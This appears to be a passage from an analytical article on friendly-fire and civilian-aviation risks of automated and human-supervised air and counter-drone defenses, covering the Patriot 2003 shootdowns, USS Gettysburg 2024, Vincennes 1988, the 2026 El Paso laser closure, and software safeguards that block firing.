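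Patriot crews switched to the system's automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War because they couldn't engage Iraqi Scud missiles quickly enough by hand. Hawley writes that self-congratulation after the war led to complacency and then to "unwarranted trust in, and reliance on, the system's automatic operating mode." He had warned about this in a 1992 working paper. The Army nonetheless staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less, and much of the remaining training consisted of rote drills. Such drills teach crews to complete each step on time but give them little practice in deciding that the software is wrong.

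Supervising an automatic weapon is also dull. Major General Michael Vane, whose question led to Hawley's study of the shootdowns, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators with little to do lose track of what is in the air, then have to work it out after the alarm sounds. Hawley argues that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. The crew of a base gun that fires once a month would have the same problem, even against slow drones.

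Heavy coalition air traffic over Iraq made misplaced trust more dangerous. The Defense Science Board reported that in 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, while only nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

Patriot's two mistakes amount to about one shootdown per 20,000 friendly sorties, so software that handled 99.995 percent of those flights correctly would have done as badly. But they were also 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements. An operator deciding whether to trust a new missile label should give more weight to the 18 percent, because it better predicts whether the next shot will be a mistake. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes the related point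 that automating the defense would have made more sense if Iraq had mounted heavy missile attacks.

The panel wanted operators to have more control, but it also criticized the equipment. The encrypted IFF mode had performed "very poorly," as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended protected corridors for returning aircraft. Militias in Iraq and Syria later learned to exploit corridors of this kind.

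After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. A ballistic missile may hit before the approval comes. No more missiles came during the invasion, so nobody learned whether the restriction would have kept Patriot units from intercepting one in time. Similar restrictions were still in place as of 2017.

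The Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong and has added oversight of engagement decisions. Trainees practice on scenarios like the 2003 incidents and learn to query the system about its labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened training much and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 kept happening during tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned.

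Hawley thinks large missile attacks require automatic fire, and that operators who distrust the software too much could be overwhelmed during such an attack. He mostly criticizes the Army for using a setting designed for these attacks when many friendly aircraft were flying.

### Two shots from USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The ship's captain had decided to engage, so the software did not fire on its own. Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defense for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. The group had spent hours defending itself against Houthi drones and cruise missiles, and US Central Command said ships and aircraft had shot down several of them, Fortune (2024) reported.

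The first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft, was preparing to land on the carrier. According to Shukla, it was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, about half the speed of the Silkworm missile that Iraq fired toward USS Missouri in 1991. Gettysburg's crew mistook it for an anti-ship cruise missile. By Shukla's timeline, the ship detected two tracks at 11:23 p.m. Greenwich time, fired at the first a minute later and at the second about 40 seconds after that. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, puts both shots between 11:25 and 11:26.

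The captain had little reliable information. Shukla writes that the ship's encrypted IFF had failed an average of 11 times a day during the previous week. It failed five more times in the five hours before the shooting, and the crew reset it without reporting the failures up the chain of command. The people on watch did not know it wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

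Other sources of information were also weak. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar problems. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing on the night's mission, but they didn't include the plan for the defending fighters. Observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, so two jets with no friendly identification looked like a threat.

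The first jet's crew saw the missile launch and assumed it was aimed at a drone. The two aviators ejected when the missile turned toward them, and rescuers recovered both. The crew of the second jet, about five nautical miles behind, saw the explosion and then another missile coming. The pilot accelerated and prepared to eject, but the missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind the aircraft. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

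The Navy held the captain responsible. The investigation called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent," Task & Purpose reported, but also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together, poor cohesion in the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser," meaning that the people around the captain did not challenge him effectively.

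Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. Another reportedly recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its investigation and relied on unnamed sources, so these details may be wrong. If they are right, two people knew enough to prevent the shot, but neither told the captain aloud.

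Eyer also says that Aegis automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire if it gets a valid encrypted reply. If so, working IFF would have prevented the captain's mistake. A counter-drone system could use the same kind of lock to stop its operator from firing on friendly drones, at least those large enough to carry a transponder.

Officers aboard Truman could have stopped the engagement too. The strike group used "command by negation," which let Gettysburg's crew fire on their own judgment unless a superior countermanded them. This closely resembles supervised automatic fire, with a human crew in place of the software. A call of "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio, but the carrier's battle watch captain did not order a halt for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A halt would have prevented the second launch only if it had reached Gettysburg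 within about 40 seconds of the first.

According to TWZ, the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including an IFF problem that affected cruisers and other warships. It also started 15 training initiatives. Better IFF would help future captains and make automatic fire safer if a ship ever needed it.

### Automatic fire, human approval and human error

The table compares the four incidents. "Approval of a label" means that a person accepted a classification made by software.

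| Incident | What the system or crew took the target for | Closest category | Time to decide | IFF | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Tornado, March 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Approval of a label, though the mode is uncertain | About a minute | No reply; the jet had a fault | 2 |
| US fighter attacks Patriot radar, 2003 | Enemy missile battery | Human error, after a mistaken Patriot track | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None reported |
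| Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Ballistic missile that did not exist | Automatic fire, set off by a misunderstood order | Undisclosed | Probably no help against a false track | 1 |
| Gettysburg and two F/A-18Fs, December 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Human error, with faulty equipment | One to three minutes for the first shot | Ship's system unreliable | 0 |

The Gettysburg shootdown could also be a case of a person approving a label assigned by software, because public accounts don't make clear whether software or an operator first identified the jets as missiles. Only the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 clearly involved automatic fire. A rule requiring a person to approve each shot might have prevented it, if that person had questioned the false track. The rule would not have changed what happened on Gettysburg, where a person approved both shots. People also shoot down friendly aircraft with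 little prompting from software, as Yuugiri's gunnery officer did in 1996.

Time alone doesn't explain why some supervisors perform better than others. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Gettysburg had at least as much time as many drone crews would get, but they lacked a working source of information that could contradict the target's label. A battle captain's team can be such a source, but an operator who sees only the software's own track has none.

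### The mistakes that people catch

These cases can't show how often supervisors succeed, because when an operator rejects a wrong label, the aircraft lands safely and usually nobody opens an inquiry. Suppose software mislabels 20 friendly aircraft during a war and people catch 18 of the mistakes, or 90 percent. The public would learn of two shootdowns, just as it would if the software had mislabeled only two aircraft and people had caught neither.

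Someone may have caught the mistake when Gettysburg targeted a third jet, but the published accounts don't explain why the ship held fire. According to Air Force Times, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, which suggests that crews had made many correct decisions before this incident. However, that figure doesn't include friendly aircraft that crews assessed and did not fire on.

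The 2003 error rate is also uncertain. If Patriot's 11 engagements were independent trials, two mistakes would be consistent with a long-run error rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. They weren't really independent, because commanders changed the procedures after the Tornado was shot down. A few cases are enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, and often to establish how it failed, but not to establish whether automatic fire or human approval is safer.

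A fair count would also include the hostile targets that a supervisor wrongly lets through. An operator who vetoed shots by coin toss would prevent half of the mistaken shots, but also half of the correct ones. The table assumes that a good supervisor rejects 90 percent of false alarms and only 5 percent of true ones. It applies these illustrative rates to Patriot's 11 engagements and to the three situations in the earlier table of false alarms.

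| Situation | False alarms | True alarms | Mistaken shots prevented | Hostile targets let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home base in peacetime | 20 | 4.9 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Overseas base under occasional attack | 4 | 19.6 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | 2 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Night raid on a base with most drones grounded | 0.2 | 49 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

At the home base, this supervisor prevents 18 mistaken shots and lets almost no armed drones through. In the night raid, the same supervisor prevents an average of only 0.2 mistaken shots and lets two or three armed drones through. Requiring human approval in the raid would be hard to justify unless the friendly aircraft at risk had people aboard. But nobody has published a catch rate for real crews, and the 90 percent assumed here may be much too high for tired operators trained to trust the software.

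An experiment could measure how much a false "hostile" label sways crews. Testers would show all crews the same recorded tracks of friendly aircraft and randomly choose which crews also saw the label. If half of the crews with the label fired and a quarter of those without it did, testers would need about 58 crews in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. The test would also need long, quiet watches between alarms, because constant targets would remove the boredom that worried Vane.

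Testers should also vary the display. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, whose case studies include a comparison of Patriot and Aegis, concludes that interfaces contribute to over-reliance on automation even among highly trained users such as pilots. One group of crews might see only the word "missile," while another sees "possible missile, no IFF reply, IFF last confirmed working five hours ago." If the longer message led crews to reject more false labels without rejecting many more true ones, the Army could improve human supervision by changing the display.

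## What automated engagement risks for civilian aircraft

The friendly jets that Patriot crews and USS Gettysburg shot down carried one or two people each. An airliner can carry 300, and its pilots may not know that counter-drone defenses are operating nearby. Defenders or their software might mistake the airliner for a threat and fire at it, or a shot aimed at a real drone might hit it. Better identification makes mistaken attacks less likely but does little about stray shots, because a crew can identify a drone correctly and still hit an aircraft behind it.

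### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded what its radar measured and which buttons the crew pressed, so investigators could compare the crew's reports with the data second by second. Their findings appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

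Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. About three minutes later, an operator announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. He had seen an IFF reply in a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. But he had left his query pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew away from it, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's Aegis system never linked the military code to the airliner and recorded only the ordinary code that the airport tower had assigned.

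The crew also got the altitude wrong. The data tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that it was descending. The captain's air-defense adviser passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the airliner climbing. The large screens the captain watched could not show altitude. Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer, convinced he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

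The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. When one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The airliner didn't answer repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilots were busy with the climb and not listening to the emergency frequency. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

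The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on its data alone. People introduced the mistakes in this case, which counts against expecting human judgment to correct a machine's errors.

Automatic fire would not necessarily have spared the airliner. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that a correct altitude would have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still flying toward the ship and ignoring warnings. A weapon set to fire on any such aircraft would also have fired. Crews had standing guidance to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy," which the head of US Central Command later ordered corrected. However, one of the ship's automatic rules for labeling enemies applied only above 55,000 feet and 1,150 knots, and the airliner was flying at 380 knots.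 Whether software would have done better than the crew depends on which of these rules controlled the weapon.

### Which aircraft resemble drones

Criteria written for small drones would easily have excluded Flight 655, which was many times larger and was flying far higher than most small drones and more than three and a half times as fast as a Shahed. The same criteria give much less protection to aircraft that fly low and slowly. The speeds and heights in the table are rough, typical values.

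| Aircraft | Speed and height | What separates it from a small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner in cruise | 500 miles an hour at 35,000 feet | Speed, height and size |
| Airliner about to land | 160 miles an hour, below 1,000 feet in the last three miles | Size, and speed by a narrow margin |
| Light airplane near a runway | 70 to 120 miles an hour, below 1,000 feet | Size |
| Crop duster | 120 to 150 miles an hour, about 10 feet above the field | Size |
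| Medical helicopter | Hovering to 150 miles an hour, often below 1,000 feet | Size |
| Ultralight or powered paraglider | 25 to 60 miles an hour, often below 1,000 feet | Size, but only slightly from larger drones |

Size therefore matters most near the ground, but radar doesn't measure it directly. Radar operators aboard Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one at any angle. A light airplane flying straight at a radar may also reflect much less of the signal than it does from the side. A camera helps in clear weather, but a base that relies on size to protect light airplanes needs a sensor that can measure size.

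Some drones weigh as much as small crewed airplanes, so weight limits don't remove the risk to civilian aircraft either. The Army wants its next production laser to work against drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, according to *US military’s urgent push for laser weapons behind El Paso airport shutdown* (Britzky, 2026). For many years, that was also the US weight limit for most light-sport airplanes, which can carry two people.

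Some of these aircraft are also hard to identify electronically. Commercial UAV News' *The Rising Threat Landscape* notes that pilots flying by sight in uncontrolled airspace near the ground may legally fly without broadcasting their position. The article argues for requiring these broadcasts and cites a gyrocopter (a one-person aircraft with a free-spinning rotor) that landed near the US Capitol in 2015. An automatic gun set to target slow, low, unidentified objects could well have fired on its pilot.

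### How far a stray shot reaches

A laser beam that misses its target keeps going until it hits something or spreads out enough to be harmless. Part of the beam may pass the drone's edges even during an accurate shot, and all of it continues if the drone falls out of its path before the laser switches off.

Suppose a 20-kilowatt laser sends out a beam ten centimeters wide and focuses it on a drone one kilometer away. Past the drone, the beam spreads again at the same angle at which it narrowed. Its approximate width at a distance *R* is:

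width = 10 cm × (*R* − 1 km) ÷ 1 km

At two kilometers the beam is again ten centimeters wide. At ten kilometers it is 90 centimeters wide and delivers about 31,000 watts per square meter, roughly 30 times as much as full sunlight.

An airliner flying at 250 miles an hour would cross that part of the beam in less than a hundredth of a second, too little time for the laser to damage its skin. The pilots' eyes are more vulnerable. These lasers usually emit invisible infrared light, so a pilot wouldn't blink or look away. A common safety limit for a ten-second exposure is about 50 watts per square meter, and in perfectly clear air this beam would exceed that limit out to about 225 kilometers. Haze, turbulence and imperfect optics would shorten that range, but it would probably still be many times the distance to the drone.

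The beam also keeps climbing beyond the drone. If the drone is 100 meters up and one kilometer away, the beam will be about 1,000 meters up at ten kilometers, a height airliners pass through as they descend toward airports. Firing down from a hill at a low drone is much safer because the ground stops the beam.

Physical weapons leave debris in the air for longer. If an interceptor hits a Shahed flying at 120 miles an hour at a height of 300 meters, the wreck falls for about eight seconds and lands about 420 meters farther on, ignoring air resistance. A light fragment that falls at five meters a second takes a minute to land, and a wind of ten meters a second carries it 600 meters in that time. Aircraft below may have no time to avoid the debris, and pieces on a runway can damage an engine long after the engagement.

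An interceptor that misses its target could travel much farther than falling wreckage or the gun rounds that come down around a base, and unlike them, it could home in on another aircraft. At 280 kilometers an hour, an interceptor with five minutes of battery left could fly another 23 kilometers unless it had a way to return, land or destroy itself.

### The closure of El Paso's airspace

Late on Tuesday, February 10, 2026, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace within ten nautical miles of the airport in El Paso, Texas, up to about 18,000 feet. It lifted the order roughly eight hours later.

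Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA and the military had responded to a Mexican cartel's drone. Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*, give a different cause, citing sources who said the Pentagon wanted to use a counter-drone laser before a safety meeting with the FAA planned for February 20. The reporters could not establish whether anyone had fired the laser.

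A US official then told NPR (*El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026) that Customs and Border Protection had fired a laser earlier that week with the Pentagon's permission. The agency took the target for a cartel drone, but it now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon. Britzky reports that Hegseth had approved lending the agency the laser.

Most likely, therefore, the border agency fired at a balloon, and the FAA then closed the airspace because it was worried about further use of the laser. The cartel-drone explanation is weaker because, as Muntean and colleagues note, the head of US Northern Command had counted more than a thousand drone incursions a month along the border, and these did not normally close airports.

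It is less clear how much the FAA knew beforehand. The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* cites reports that officials had told the FAA about a ten-day period in which they would use the laser, but not about the shot itself. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez was still seeking an official account, according to Lopez's *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (2026).

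None of these accounts mentions damage to an aircraft, but the closure forced medical evacuation flights to divert to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away. People chose the target and fired, so the incident isn't evidence about automatic fire. It does show that even when a person approves an engagement, someone still needs to tell the people who manage air traffic.

### Tests, an agreement and a memorandum

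A second, smaller closure followed later that month, after soldiers shot down the border agency's drone. The Pentagon and the FAA then arranged laser tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to "specifically address FAA safety concerns," according to the Los Angeles Times' *After airspace snafus, Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (2026).

On April 10 they signed an agreement on safety precautions, as the Associated Press' *FAA* (2026) reported. The FAA (2026) said its assessment found that the lasers "do not present an increased risk to the flying public." The FAA's judgment deserves weight because the agency had been willing to close a city's airspace over the same weapon two months earlier. But its statement doesn't include the precautions or the test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the finding depends on the lasers' distance from a busy airport.

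Hegseth has since said the border deployment showed that lasers can operate safely alongside civilian aviation. Ryan's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (2026) reports 11 shootdowns, which are too few to confirm this. Even if none of them endangered an airplane, the true share of shootdowns that do could be as high as 24 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The FAA's tests are probably better evidence than this record, but the public can't examine them.

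The government also restricted drone flights below 400 feet within 1.15 miles of the border in October to keep other drones away (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*). This should reduce the number of harmless drones that crews have to identify, but it doesn't protect an airplane ten kilometers behind the target. The military also plans to deploy counter-drone lasers at Cape Canaveral (Altman, 2026, *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport*), so precautions designed for the border will have to work near a spaceport too.

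On November 9, 2026, the government announced a broader memorandum among the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice. According to *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026), the FAA will quickly assess the risks of proposed counter-drone systems, share technical data on unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the danger. The FAA can also restrict airspace or take other measures of its own if it wants more protection.

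The FAA can move aircraft away from a weapon, a power it used at El Paso, but the government didn't say in its announcement that the FAA can stop the military from using one. The memorandum, which the agencies did not publish, may give the FAA more authority than they announced. The government also didn't say whether a person must approve each shot.

### Safeguards that stop a weapon from firing

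A weapon's software can be designed to block a shot when an aircraft is in danger. The FAA has not said which controls the border lasers use, so the numbers here only illustrate how such safeguards can work.

The simplest safeguard is a blocked sector, a range of directions in which the weapon can't fire. It needs no information about individual aircraft, so it still works if a radio or radar fails. But it can leave a large gap in the base's defenses. If a laser stands five kilometers to one side of the middle of a straight, ten-kilometer approach path, blocking the whole path prevents it from firing across a quarter of the horizon. A base could reduce the gap by blocking the sector only when aircraft are using the runway.

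Position feeds allow smaller and more temporary gaps. Most airplanes around large airports broadcast their positions about once a second, and software can block the laser whenever its beam would pass too close to one. The margin has to allow for how far the airplane has moved since its last report:

angle in degrees ≈ 57 × speed × age of the report ÷ distance

If a position report is two seconds old, the laser needs a margin of about 1.3 degrees around an airliner flying at 250 miles an hour ten kilometers away, and about three degrees around a light airplane flying at 120 miles an hour two kilometers away. The feed won't include an airplane that isn't broadcasting. Broadcast positions usually come from satellite navigation, so a base that jams navigation signals to stop a drone could also disable the safeguard on its own laser.

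A laser needs a sensor that monitors the area around the beam and switches it off when anything other than the target approaches. If the sensor covers one degree on each side, an airliner ten kilometers away will take about 1.6 seconds to get from the edge of the covered area to the beam. A light airplane one kilometer away will take only 0.3 seconds. An operator would probably react too late to protect the light airplane, but software could cut the power in time. Automatic shutoff suits lasers especially well because the danger ends almost as soon as the beam does, whereas rounds already in the air remain dangerous after a gun stops firing.

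Air traffic controllers can act earlier than any of these devices. They can delay a takeoff or turn an airplane away before the crew fires, and tell the crew about a medical helicopter missing from the feed. To do this, controllers need a working phone or radio link and enough warning. The false collision alerts near Reagan National Airport, like the El Paso closure, followed a failure to give the FAA proper notice.

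All these safeguards use automation to prevent firing, not to start it. Automatic fire that wrongly labels an airplane as hostile may kill people, while a safeguard that wrongly detects an airplane near the beam makes the crew hold a shot it can often take a few seconds later. A weapon that needs a person's approval would remain semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive with such a safeguard, because the software could only block an attack on a target the person had selected. Supporters of automatic fire and supporters of shot-by-shot approval could both accept this kind of safeguard.

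The software lock aboard Vincennes checked that the crew had followed the procedure, but it did not check whether the target was an airliner. A missile operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, and the software blocked him because a colleague had not completed the authorization steps. Once the colleague pressed the right button, the launch went ahead. The ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode at the time, but its hold-fire control was on.

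Blocking fire can also lead to deaths. If a safeguard wrongly blocked one shot in 20, it would stop two or three shots in a raid of 50 drones. An attacker could cause more shots to be blocked by flying drones along an airliner's route or broadcasting the positions of airplanes that don't exist, since civilian position broadcasts aren't encrypted. A base under heavy attack may therefore need a way to override the safeguard. If the base is beside a working airport, its commander could require two people to agree to the override, one of them in contact with air traffic control.
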